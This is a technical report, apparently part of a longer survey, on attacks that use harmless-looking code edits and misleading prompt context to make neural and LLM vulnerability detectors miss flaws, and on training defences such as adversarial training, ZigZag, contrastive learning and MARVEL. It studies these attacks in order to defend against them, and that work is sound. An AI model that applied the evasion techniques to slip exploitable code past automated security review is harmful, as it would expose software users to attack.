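# Adversarial training and other defences for neural vulnerability detectors: how far they restore robustness

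## Vulnerability detectors and the harmless edits that mislead them

A vulnerability detector is a trained model that takes source code, usually the text of one function, and labels it vulnerable or not. Code is vulnerable if it contains a mistake an attacker can exploit, such as a missing length check that lets an oversized message overwrite the program's memory. Programmers have long looked for such mistakes with static analysers, which apply hand-written rules to code without running it, and fuzzers, which run a program on many malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Neural detectors instead learn to find them from labelled examples. Software teams now include these detectors in the automatic checks that code must pass before it is added to a product, so a flaw they miss has a fair chance of shipping.

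The correct label for a piece of code depends only on what the code does, but detectors learn from how it looks. A detector may therefore change its answer when a programmer renames a variable, adds a comment or turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop. These are behaviour-preserving edits, which change neither what the program does nor any flaw in it. Code is called clean if nobody has edited it to attack the detector, and a clean score is one measured on such code. Robustness is how well a detector keeps its correct answers after such attacking edits.

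### What a detector takes in and returns

*LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines detection as a yes-or-no classification. The detector VD takes source code C and returns Y = VD(C), where Y is 1 if the code is vulnerable and 0 otherwise. Some detectors also return a severity score or the type of flaw, usually as an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types. Much of the work the paper reviews only classifies single functions as vulnerable or not. This is a limitation because whether a function is safe can depend on what its callers pass to it, and the callers are not in the input.

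A large language model (LLM) prompted to detect vulnerabilities also takes the text around the code as input. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the detector as a function of both context and code. The study kept the code fixed and changed only the context, for example by crediting the code to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior. Verdicts shifted in all eight models tested. Susceptibility averaged 33.2% for the way the prompt framed the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict supplied with the code and 18.4% for the author's standing. Precision hardly changed. The context made models more or less likely to raise an alarm, but no better at finding flaws. A test of code edits therefore has to hold the prompt constant, because a rise in the number of flaws reported may only mean that the model raises alarms more readily.

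The earliest neural detectors were recurrent networks such as VulDeePecker (2018), which process code token by token and carry a running state forward. Graph networks such as Devign (2019) came next. They turn a function into a graph, with nodes for its statements and expressions and edges for its syntax, control flow and data flow, and update each node using its neighbours. Then came code transformers such as CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, which researchers pre-train on a large body of code and fine-tune on labelled functions. The newest detectors are LLMs, either prompted without further training or fine-tuned for the task. Across 58 studies, Sheng and colleagues counted 33 different language models, and decoder-only models of the GPT type made up 67.1% of all uses. The type of model also affects which defences are possible. Adversarial training, which trains a detector on the edited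 copies it gets most wrong, requires access to the model's weights, so it isn't available to someone who uses an LLM only through an API.

Five datasets recur in this literature:

- Devign holds about 26,000 C functions from open-source projects, in roughly equal parts vulnerable and not. CodeXGLUE, a collection of benchmarks for code models, includes it, so papers use either name.
- VulDeePecker, the dataset behind the detector of that name, holds "code gadgets", groups of related lines cut out of C and C++ programs, with buffer errors and resource-management errors as the flaws.
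- BigVul holds about 189,000 C and C++ functions from real projects and covers 91 types of weakness.
- PrimeVul holds about 236,000 C and C++ functions with more careful labels, and covers more than 140 types.
- SARD, the Software Assurance Reference Dataset, holds over 170,000 mostly synthetic programs in several languages, built around known flaws.

The choice of dataset affects how reliable a robustness figure is. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, point out that BigVul contains wrong labels and overlap between its training and test sets, problems that PrimeVul's creators addressed by manual curation and stricter removal of duplicates. Wrong labels can inflate robustness scores, because a detector that keeps flagging a harmless function mislabelled "vulnerable" after every edit is counted as robust.

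### One function, three edits

The C function below copies a number of 16-byte items into a new block of memory.

```c
char *copy_items(const char *src, unsigned int count)
{
    unsigned int size = count * 16;
    char *buf = malloc(size);
    if (buf == NULL)
        return NULL;
    for (unsigned int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        memcpy(buf + i * 16, src + i * 16, 16);
    return buf;
}
```

The flaw is in the multiplication. On most machines an `unsigned int` has 32 bits, so a result above 4,294,967,295 wraps round and starts again from zero. If an attacker sets `count` to 268,435,457, multiplying it by 16 gives 4,294,967,312, which wraps to 16. The function then allocates 16 bytes and starts a loop of 268 million passes. The first pass fills the block, and the second writes beyond its end.

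Here is the same function after a renaming, an added comment and a branch that can never run:

```c
char *copy_items(const char *src, unsigned int count)
{
    /* copy the items into a new buffer */
    unsigned int n = count * 16;
    if (0) {
        n = 0;
    }
    char *buf = malloc(n);
    if (buf == NULL)
        return NULL;
    for (unsigned int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        memcpy(buf + i * 16, src + i * 16, 16);
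    return buf;
}
```

With the same `count`, `n` becomes 16, the branch does not run because its condition is always false, and `malloc` allocates 16 bytes. The second pass of the loop again writes beyond them, so the flaw remains. An optimising compiler would normally produce the same machine instructions from both versions, since it drops comments, local names and unreachable branches.

A neural detector has no such stage. A transformer receives the second version as a longer sequence of tokens without the word `size`, which often appears near allocation bugs in training data. In a graph network, the renaming changes the labels on a few nodes but not the graph's shape, while the dead branch adds nodes and edges. The three edits therefore don't affect every family of detector equally.

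A small edit can also repair the bug by accident. If the new line had been `if (count > 1000) return NULL;`, it would have looked just as harmless but fixed the flaw. A detector that then answered "not vulnerable" would be right, but a careless experimenter would count it as fooled. Researchers guard against this by restricting or checking their edits. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), two annotators marked the lines that cause each flaw, and the 26 kinds of edit had to leave those lines unchanged. Sun and colleagues compiled their edited functions and found that 90.9% of the renamed ones still built. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest checks in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, for which they edited whole codebases. They rebuilt each one, ran its own tests, compared outputs on inputs gathered from 48 hours of fuzzing, and replayed the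 input that triggers the flaw. They then reviewed 63 edits by hand and found five that still changed how the program handles null pointers. Those five did not affect the flaws under test, but "behaviour-preserving" in this literature generally means that an edit passed the checks the researchers ran.

### Four kinds of edit

Renaming changes the name of a variable or function everywhere it appears, so that every use still refers to the same thing. The new name may be meaningless or misleading, such as one that suggests a function performs a check when it doesn't.

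Insertion edits add text that does not change the program's result. The test in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) consists of such insertions, including unreachable code, comments, extra spaces and extra line breaks. Deleting comments, the reverse edit, also leaves the result unchanged.

Reordering swaps things whose order makes no difference, such as two independent declarations.

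Restructuring changes the constructs in a piece of code but not its behaviour. Mild forms include turning an `if`-`else` chain into a `switch`, replacing a loop with a recursive function, and moving a few repeated lines into a helper function, which programmers do every day. Virtualisation is an extreme form that translates a function into instructions for a small made-up machine and ships them with an interpreter.

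In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) group such edits by whether they disturb the code's layout, data flow or control flow. Their 19 techniques fit the four kinds above fairly well, though far more of them are restructuring than reordering.

### Scores, and the restored share

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 functions, 100 are vulnerable. A detector flags 70 of the vulnerable functions and 90 of the 900 safe ones.

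The false-positive rate is the share of safe functions that the detector flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. The false-negative rate is the share of vulnerable functions that it misses, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that it catches, here 70%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 70 out of 160, or about 44%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives about 54% here. F1 is harder to inflate than recall because it falls when either precision or recall is poor. A detector that flags every function has perfect recall, even on edited code.

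If someone then edits the vulnerable functions and the detector misses 35 of the 70 it had found, the attack success rate is 50%. Sun and colleagues calculate this rate only over the vulnerabilities found in clean code, because an edit cannot hide a flaw the detector had already missed. Counting those earlier misses as failed attacks would make a weak detector look robust.

A defence ought to win back what the attack took. The restored share measures how much of it the defence recovers:

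restored share = (attacked score with defence − attacked score without defence) ÷ (clean score without defence − attacked score without defence)

The undefended detector's recall falls from 70% to 35% under attack. If a defended version scores 56% under the same attack, the restored share is (56 − 35) ÷ (70 − 35) = 21 ÷ 35, or 60%. A share of 0% means the defence recovered none of the lost recall, 100% means it recovered all of it, and a negative share means it lowered recall further.

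The attack success rate can make the same defence look more effective. Suppose the defended detector finds only 64 of the 100 flaws on clean code, and still finds 56 of those under attack. Its attack success rate is 8 out of 64, or 12.5%, against 50% before the defence. But the defended detector also misses six flaws on clean code that the undefended one found, and the attack success rate leaves these out. The restored share includes them because it always compares with the undefended detector's score on clean code. When the attack barely hurts the undefended detector, though, the restored share's denominator is close to zero and the result is noise.

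### What undefended detectors lose

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of security in AI for code that adds new experiments, compared UniXcoder, a transformer they fine-tuned on BigVul, with six LLMs prompted without examples: Llama 4, Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o3. On clean BigVul functions, UniXcoder reached an F1 of about 0.85 and the LLMs between 0.61 and 0.66. Part of that gap arises because UniXcoder had learned from the same dataset, including its wrong labels and the overlap between its training and test data, while the LLMs were not fine-tuned on it.

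Wu and colleagues then applied six hand-made edits that don't change whether a function is vulnerable. These included misleading function names, a dangerous library call used safely, and a sanitising call that doesn't fix the flaw. Some of the added calls run, so the edits change the program's execution even though they preserve the flaw. Misleading function names and the useless sanitiser misled both LLMs and UniXcoder, while renaming variables to alarming words mostly failed. The safely used dangerous call made Qwen3, Claude and Gemini more likely to answer "vulnerable" and other models less likely to.

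Averaged over the edits, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4.4% in relative terms and UniXcoder's by 6.1%. Claude, o3 and Qwen3 lost between 13% and 15%, and Llama 4 lost 18.7%. Gemini, which had the best clean F1 of the six LLMs, lost the most at 19.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy and robustness are close to unrelated. Seven models is a small sample for a claim about correlation, and UniXcoder, which ranked first on clean code and second in robustness, does not fit a simple trade-off. Even so, a model's clean score is not enough to judge its robustness.

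GPT-4o's first place is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Its accuracy on C++ functions rose by 6.7% under the edits, which Wu and colleagues attribute largely to its poor performance on one group of clean functions. A model that starts with low accuracy can't lose much, and the restored share is meaningless for a model that gains accuracy under attack, because there is no loss to restore.

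Li and colleagues ran a wider test, with 15 LLMs from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters and 565 vulnerable files in Solidity (a language for blockchain contracts), C, C++ and Python. They also used a stricter criterion, counting a detection only if the model named the right type of flaw. Their most surprising result is how often an edit helped. Across all combinations of C file, model and edit, the edit made the model miss a flaw it had found in 8.4% of cases and find one it had missed in 7.1%. For Solidity the figures were 10.7% and 8.1%. The gains offset most of the losses, so the total number of detections hardly changed even though the edits altered many individual results.

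On clean C files from PrimeVul, the 15 models named the right flaw only about 15% of the time on average. The lighter edits made them lose detections in 8.4% of all cases, which is more than half of what they had found. They gained nearly as many new detections in other files, which looks more like unstable verdicts than like a detector that tracks the code's meaning and makes occasional mistakes. The heavy edits shifted results firmly towards missed flaws. Virtualisation hid about 80% of the flaws found in C and C++, and mixing in a second programming language hid about 75%.

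When Li and colleagues loosened the criterion to a yes-or-no answer, the results reversed. Edits seldom reduced detection, and most models improved. One Qwen model with 14 billion parameters rose from 39% to 80% on PrimeVul after renaming. But every file in the test was vulnerable, so the score can't distinguish better detection from a greater tendency to flag odd-looking code. In experiments by Shahriar and colleagues, models did switch to "vulnerable" without being able to point to the flaw.

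The study by Li and colleagues also reports that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were markedly less robust. The evidence for this threshold is thin, because the smallest models tested were two with 7 billion parameters, and the paper's own summary of the finding says that larger models are often less stable.

Those models are already old. Zhu and colleagues tested the frontier models of 2026 as agents, the form in which people now use them. An agent is a model inside a harness, the program that lets it open files and run commands. Each agent received a whole codebase and had to produce an input that triggers the flaw, which rules out lucky guesses. The tasks came from CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in open-source projects. In this study the edits are meant to protect the code from an attacking agent, but the measurement is the same as for a detector given edited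 code.

Across nine model-harness pairs, agents succeeded on 32.8% of the original codebases. Six simple, traditional edits, such as renaming, adding dead code and reformatting, lowered that to 26.9%, and restructurings that Zhu and colleagues had mined from real commit histories lowered it to 19.1%.

| Model and harness | Success on original code | Relative drop under natural restructuring |
|---|---|---|
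| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53% | 39.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Code | 48% | 55.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Code | 30% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 27% | 33.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek Harness | 20% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 17% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10% | 38.0% |

Strong models lost at least as large a share as weak ones. Agents usually failed by giving a confident wrong answer. Of the failures in the trajectories that Zhu and colleagues examined, four in five ended with the agent submitting an input that triggered nothing, and one in five with an exhausted budget. The size of an edit did not determine its effect. One of the most damaging edits changed a median of 368 lines, while a renaming scheme that changed more than 7,000 did less harm.

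In the networking library Mongoose, a small refactoring was enough to mislead the agent. Two neighbouring commits contain the same vulnerability and behave identically, but in the later one a developer had moved a copy-and-transmit step into a helper function, which put two related calls in separate files. The agent found the flaw in the first version, but in the second it followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

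The sample is small, with 17 or 18 edited codebases for each edit. Zhu and colleagues also chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve, which inflates that model's starting score. When they repeated the test on eight tasks drawn at random, they saw similar or larger drops. As in Li and colleagues' study, some edits helped. Adding locks around shared data raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 16.7% to 26.7%.

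These researchers did not tailor their edits to a particular model. Wu and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o apply a fixed catalogue, and Zhu and colleagues used an agent that did not know where the flaw was. An attacker who searches for the most effective edits can mislead detectors far more often. Sun and colleagues ran such a search and hid over 87% of the detected flaws from five of six language models.

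## Defences that change how the detector is trained

Harmless edits fool a detector because of what it learned in training, so one family of defences changes the training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, which for a single program is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gives to the right label. This loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Ordinary training averages the loss over clean programs only, so it does not reward a detector for giving the same answer to two versions of one function.

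### Data augmentation

In data augmentation, the defender adds edited copies of the training programs to the training set, keeps their labels and trains as before. The copies need no new labelling because the edits don't change whether a program is vulnerable. *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) applies natural-looking rewrites to BigVul. One rewrite often fits several places in a function, so the 188,636 original functions yielded 3,233,635 new ones, about 17 for each. Copying also multiplies labelling mistakes, so the detector trains on about 18 wrongly labelled functions for each harmless one that BigVul labels "vulnerable".

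Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, used a lighter version as a baseline. They applied a randomly chosen edit to a copy of each training program and minimised the sum of the losses on the original and the edited copy. Their models predict a method's name from its body, but the training methods also apply to vulnerability detectors because they need only a program, a correct answer and a loss.

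Both versions choose edits without using the detector, and most random edits have little effect on it. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, measured this on code transformers. UniXcoder's F1 on BigVul was 0.38 on clean code and 0.36 after random renaming, but it fell to 0.18 when the new names were typical of the opposite label. Similarly, on Devign, random dead code moved UniXcoder's F1 from 0.63 to 0.62, while dead calls to functions typical of the opposite label lowered it to 0.34. A detector trained on random edits therefore trains mostly on copies it already classifies correctly, and learns little from them.

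Augmentation assumes that the attacker uses much the same kinds of edits as the defender's generator and does not search for those that cause the detector to make mistakes.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the current detector to choose the copies. Ramakrishnan and colleagues took the idea from work on image classifiers and wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

```
min over w  of  E(x,y) [ max over q in Q(k)  of  L(w, q(x), y) ]
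```

Here w stands for the model's weights, x for a program, y for its correct label and L for the loss. Q(k) is the set of all allowed sequences of up to k edits, including details such as the new name in a renaming, and q(x) is the program after the edits in one such sequence q. For fixed weights, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any of these sequences produces on x. E averages these maxima over the training programs, and the outer minimum means choosing the weights that make this average as low as possible.

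Suppose that one vulnerable program has three edited copies, and the detector gives the right label these probabilities:

| Copy | Probability of the right label | Loss | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 |

Augmentation trains on the average loss of the three copies, 0.78, while in this step adversarial training uses only copy C's loss, 1.61. The last column shows how strongly each copy pushes up the detector's raw score for the right label. For this loss, the push is 1 − p. Augmentation gives each copy a weight of one third, so C contributes 0.27 and A and B together contribute 0.2. Under adversarial training, C contributes its full 0.8, three times as much.

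All three copies share one set of weights, so improving the detector on one copy can make it worse on another. If several steps raise C to 0.5, leave B unchanged and lower A to 0.4, the average loss falls from 0.78 to 0.71 and the largest from 1.61 to 0.92. Copy A then has the largest loss, so the next step trains on A.

In a common shortcut, also called adversarial training, the defender attacks the finished detector once, adds the copies that fooled it to the training set and fine-tunes the detector. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) does this for a related task, telling code written by LLMs from code written by people, with edits to both names and structure. Sun and colleagues did something similar for a vulnerability detector built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They generated training examples by attacking that model with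 five kinds of edit, including renamings, comments and other insertions that never run. They fine-tuned it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

The worst copy can change whenever the weights do. The formula accounts for this, but the shortcut does not. In the example, a one-round defence would keep training on C after A had become the weak spot. Its examples come from the old detector's failures, and the new detector may fail in different places.

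### Why the search is only approximate

An attacker can change each pixel of an image by a tiny amount and follow the slope of the loss uphill. Source code doesn't allow such small changes, because nothing lies halfway between the names `size` and `len`, so the defender has to pick from a long list of names. If the model's vocabulary holds 10,000 words, there are about a trillion ways to rename just the parameters of a three-parameter function.

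Ramakrishnan and colleagues also proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. They started from a problem already known to be hard, which is to decide whether any string is accepted by every machine in a collection of simple machines. They built a program whose variables hold the machines' current states, and an edit that feeds every machine one more letter. The loss reaches its maximum exactly when some sequence of edits leaves all the machines accepting, so a method that always found the maximum would also solve the problem about the machines. The proof needs very long sequences of edits. With the one to five edits used in experiments, the practical obstacle is the number of combinations.

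They therefore split the search in two. They first listed the possible sequences of edit kinds and applied each one, leaving a blank wherever a name or string would go. They then used the model's gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the input, to estimate which names or strings would raise the loss most. Eight kinds of edit give 32,768 sequences of length five, too many to try at every training step, so they trained with single edits. For method naming, this also made the models more robust to sequences of five. They prepared the versions with blanks before training because applying an edit requires a separate program-analysis tool that would slow down every step.

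The loss found by such a search cannot exceed the true maximum, so adversarial training on code reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A low training loss may mean that the detector has become robust, or only that the search was weak.

The method also assumes that the defender's list of edits includes every kind the attacker uses. The eight kinds on the list were dead code, print statements, three sorts of renaming, rewritten true and false values, unrolled loops and a wrapper that catches errors. The maximum is taken only over these eight, so training leaves out any other kind of edit, however much damage it does.

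### ZigZag: two classifiers that disagree

Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, found that adding edited programs to the training set did not protect their detectors well enough. They call this method conventional adversarial training, but this report calls it data augmentation because the edited programs are chosen without using the detector.

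Li, Tang and colleagues give a geometric explanation. A detector turns a program into a list of numbers, its features, which place it as a point in a space with many dimensions. A boundary in that space separates the programs the detector calls vulnerable from the rest. They argue that training on clean and edited programs together makes the two distributions of points similar but leaves many points close to the boundary, where a small further edit can carry them across. This argument has less force against the minimum-over-maximum objective, which repeatedly trains the detector on the copies with the highest loss, and those copies are near the boundary or already beyond it.

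Some examples may lie near any single boundary, so ZigZag, their method, uses two. It has one feature generator F, which turns code into features, and two classifiers C1 and C2, which read the same features. Training has three steps:

1. Train F, C1 and C2 on clean programs with the ordinary loss. The two classifiers start from different initial weights, so that they do not come out identical.
2. Hold F fixed and train the classifiers. On clean programs they minimise the ordinary loss. On hard examples, which are edited copies that at least one classifier gets wrong, they maximise their disagreement |c1 − c2|, where c1 and c2 are the probabilities of "vulnerable" that they return. The quantity to minimise is the clean loss minus the average disagreement on hard examples.
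3. Hold C1 and C2 fixed and train F to minimise the average |c1 − c2| over all edited copies.

Steps 2 and 3 then alternate. For one of the detectors that Li, Tang and colleagues hardened, this went on for eight rounds.

For example, suppose an edited copy still contains its flaw and the detector reports "vulnerable" at scores above 0.4. C1 returns 0.55 and C2 returns 0.30, so C2 misses the flaw and the copy counts as hard. Step 2 might widen the gap from 0.25 to 0.65, with the classifiers at 0.80 and 0.15. Step 3 keeps the classifiers fixed, so it has to change the features until both give nearly the same score, perhaps 0.75 and 0.70. An attacker now needs an edit that moves the program across both classifiers' boundaries, which training has pushed apart.

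Step 2 also makes sense when both classifiers are wrong. If they return 0.10 and 0.05 for a vulnerable copy, lowering either score can barely widen the gap, so the easiest way to widen it is to raise one of them, towards the right answer.

The label of an edited copy is used only to decide which copies count as hard. It does not appear in |c1 − c2|, so features that led both classifiers to answer 0.05 would satisfy step 3 as well as features that led both to answer 0.95. The method relies on the clean programs to prevent agreement on the wrong answer. Both classifiers must stay right on those programs, so the regions where they agree should be ones that clean programs of the correct class already occupy. But if an edit moves a vulnerable function deep into the region of safe programs, both classifiers will wrongly agree that it is safe.

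Li, Tang and colleagues define their attacker more carefully than most. The edits must preserve the program's behaviour and must not obfuscate the code because, they argue, users would distrust obfuscated code from an unknown source. Experts spent about 105 hours confirming by hand that 200 edited programs still had their vulnerabilities. The attacker may use kinds of edit that the defender did not train on. In the main experiment, the attacker had eight kinds, such as splitting a function in two, and the defender trained on three of them. All eight came from a single code-transformation tool, though, so the other five may have had something in common with the three used in training.

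### Contrastive training

Whereas ZigZag compares two classifiers' answers to one program, contrastive training compares the features of different programs. It pulls the features of a program and its edited copy together and pushes those of other programs away. In *Coca*, Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024) applied it to three graph-network detectors, including Devign, because they wanted detectors whose verdicts people could explain. Many explanation tools remove parts of a function and check whether the verdict changes, so their explanations are unreliable if renaming alone can change it.

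Coca first makes a copy of each function with up to six kinds of edit:

- renaming a function or a variable
- swapping the operands of a logical operation and adjusting the operator to match
- swapping two neighbouring statements that do not depend on each other
- exchanging `for` and `while` loops
- swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and negating its condition
- turning a `switch` into `if` statements

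It applies each kind with probability 0.5, so a copy carries three edits on average. The detector's graph network turns every original and every copy into a vector z. The similarity of two programs is the dot product of their vectors, which is large when they point the same way. For program i and its copy j the loss is

```
−ln [ exp(z_i · z_j / τ)  ÷  sum over all other programs a of exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]
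```

where the sum runs over everything else in the training batch, including j. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how sharply the loss separates close rivals from distant ones. Cao and colleagues set it to 0.07.

Suppose a function has similarity 0.9 to its own edited copy, and 0.8 and 0.5 to two unrelated functions. The fraction in the brackets is then about 0.80 and the loss is 0.22. If the edits lower the copy's similarity to 0.7, the first unrelated function becomes the closer match and the loss rises to 1.65. Training lowers the loss by changing the network until the copy is the closest match again. The calculation uses no labels, so training can also include functions that nobody has checked for flaws.

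Cao and colleagues add a second loss that uses labels, because earlier work found that robustness from label-free training can disappear when the model is later fine-tuned on labelled data. The second loss has the same form as the first but treats all functions with the same label as matches, so vulnerable functions move closer to one another, as do safe ones. Coca trains the network on a weighted average of the two losses, then freezes it and trains only a classifier on top, so the features learned in contrastive training do not change.

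The second loss trains the network to place functions with the same label close together, even when their flaws have little else in common, such as a missing length check and a use of freed memory. The first loss pushes apart any two different functions in the batch, even if they contain the same flaw.

Coca chooses its edits at random and does not search for edited copies that the network handles badly, so it is closer to augmentation than to adversarial training. An attacker who deliberately combines the same six kinds of edit can create copies that random choice seldom produces.

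*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) moves contrastive training to an earlier stage, before fine-tuning for any particular task. It continues the pre-training of four code encoders, treating several edited versions of each program as matches. The method uses only code, whereas an earlier contrastive method needed code paired with English descriptions and relied on edits that could change a program's behaviour or break its syntax. The evaluation tasks were finding duplicate code and classifying programs by what they do, so the method's value for vulnerability detection is still an extrapolation.

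Pulling behaviour-preserving copies together can teach a detector to ignore too much, including a small edit that repairs the flaw, like the early return that would have fixed `copy_items`. *VISION* trains graph networks to notice such edits. An LLM makes a minimal change to the code that reverses its correct label, and the network learns from both versions with their opposite labels. Together with behaviour-preserving copies, these pairs expose a detector to large changes that may leave the label alone and small ones that reverse it. *VISION* makes no direct assumption about an attacker's edits, but it does assume that the LLM has really fixed or introduced the flaw. If the LLM fails, a wrong label enters the training set.

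### Adding noise to the embeddings

The defences described so far edit the code itself. A neural network first turns every token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that can be changed in small steps. A defender can therefore leave the code alone and follow the gradient to the small shift in the embeddings that most increases the detector's loss. Approximating the inner maximum this way takes far less computation.

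Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training*, built a method called MARVEL on this idea in 2024. They add noise only to the embeddings of identifiers, the names of variables and functions, because the strongest attacks on code models at the time mostly renamed things. The noise starts as random numbers. Names that matter more to the model get more of it, and the measure of importance is attention, the weight that a transformer gives to each token when it computes its output. With m names in a function, name i gets its random noise multiplied by

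```
r_i = m × (attention on name i ÷ total attention on all names) + 1
```

If three names hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the attention, the multipliers are 2.5, 1.9 and 1.6. Every occurrence of a name gets the same noise, just as a real renaming changes every occurrence in the same way.

To find the worst noise, MARVEL then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise, moves the noise a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks it back if it leaves a permitted region around zero. It repeats this three times for each batch and trains the model on the result.

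Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation*, used nearly the same procedure in EDAT (embedding-layer driven adversarial training). EDAT also scales the initial random noise by attention, refines it over several gradient steps and keeps it within a bound, here 0.02. Its models predict the type of flaw and the lines that contain it, rather than only whether the code is vulnerable. The loss has three parts: cross-entropy (the −ln p of ordinary training) for the type, focal loss for the lines, and a term that penalises differences between the predictions with and without noise. Focal loss, which gives little weight to easy examples, is used for the lines because only 0.88% of those in BigVul are vulnerable.

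Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to make up for the shortage of examples of rare flaws, and defending against attackers was a secondary concern. The gains they report are therefore on ordinary test data. For example, CodeT5's F1 on flaw types rose from 62.5% to 74.8%.

EDAT checks that the noise respects the program's syntax and data flow. It is hard to see what this check can catch, because the noise shifts embeddings and leaves the code, and so the program's behaviour, unchanged. A shifted embedding also need not match any name that a programmer could type. Training on such points makes the model stable in a small region around each real name's embedding, but another real name's embedding may lie outside that region. Renaming may also change the number of tokens, because models break long names into pieces, and in that case it does more than shift existing vectors.

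Wang and colleagues hoped that adding noise to the embeddings would simulate any change an attacker might make. But both methods prepare a detector only for small changes in the vectors of names. The noise does not imitate dead code or restructured loops, which add tokens and move others.

### Mutual learning between two models

Noise can also hurt. A model that trains only on blurred names may do worse on clean code, and MARVEL's second part exists to prevent this. It trains two copies of the same model side by side. One, M_a, receives the noisy embeddings, and the other, M_c, receives the clean ones. Each has to predict the right label and also to agree with its partner:

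```
loss of M_a = (1 − α) × (−ln p_a) + α × KL(p_c, p_a)
loss of M_c = (1 − α) × (−ln p_c) + α × KL(p_a, p_c)
```

In the −ln terms, p_a and p_c are the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move further apart. Wang and colleagues set α, the weight on agreement, to 0.3.

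With the agreement term, each model's loss equals the ordinary loss with a softened label, plus an amount that does not depend on the model being trained. The softened label is 0.7 times the true label plus 0.3 times the partner's probability. Suppose that a function is vulnerable, and that M_c gives it a probability of 0.9 while M_a, hampered by noise, gives it 0.6. The target for M_a is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, and the target for M_c is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. Training therefore pushes M_a's probability up substantially and M_c's down slightly, which teaches M_c to be less confident in answers that depend on names.

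After training both models, MARVEL freezes them, joins their last internal representations into one vector and trains a new classifier on it. At detection time the code goes through both models, and M_a again receives noise, but without the gradient search. This noise is random, so the same function can get slightly different scores on two runs unless the defender keeps the noise constant.

Wang and colleagues tested MARVEL on four tasks, including vulnerability detection, using CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, which are all small models by current standards. They report lower attack success rates in all 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack.

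### Averaging out misleading cues

Rahman and colleagues designed CausalVul to cancel the cues that edits exploit. One function from the video library FFmpeg contains a memory leak, and CodeBERT gave it a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable. Changing names in its code lowered the probability to 0.23, even though the leak comes from how the function allocates and frees memory. In the training data, certain names are correlated with certain labels, perhaps because particular projects or programmers favour those names.

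The remedy comes from the statistics of cause and effect. Write m for the names in a function. An ordinary detector in effect weighs its evidence by P(m | x), the names that come with this particular code x. CausalVul aims for

```
P(y | do(x)) = sum over m of P(y | x, m) × P(m)
```

in which P(m) is how common the names are in general. The notation do(x) means that somebody has set the code to x, which cuts its link to whoever usually writes such code. Suppose that a function gets 0.9 when it carries names typical of vulnerable code and 0.4 with names typical of safe code, and that the two sorts are equally common. An attacker who renames the variables can move an ordinary detector from 0.9 to 0.4. The sum gives 0.65 in both cases.

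During training, CausalVul passes a function x through an existing detector to get a representation r. It then picks a second function x′ that has the same label but different code, and that shares many of x's names or is edited to share them. The first four of the transformer's twelve layers turn x′ into a representation of surface features, and a small classifier learns to predict the label from both representations. The names in x′ indicate the right label as well as those in x do, so the classifier can take that cue from the second representation and use r for the rest. At detection time, CausalVul pairs r with each of 40 functions drawn at random from the training set and averages the 40 predictions.

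The averaging removes only the information that the classifier has learned to use from the second representation. The names in x still influence r, because r comes from an unmodified detector, and nothing forces the classifier to ignore that influence. The causal argument is also incomplete, because the formula is valid if the names act on the code but not if they are a consequence of it, and the paper describes the relation both ways. CausalVul is perhaps better judged as a practical way to average over names than as a proof that only causes remain.

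The method also requires the defender to specify in advance which cues are misleading. Rahman and colleagues chose variable names and the names of called functions, and left other cues to later work. The average therefore does not cover other changes an attacker might make, such as restructuring loops.

### Training LLM detectors by reward

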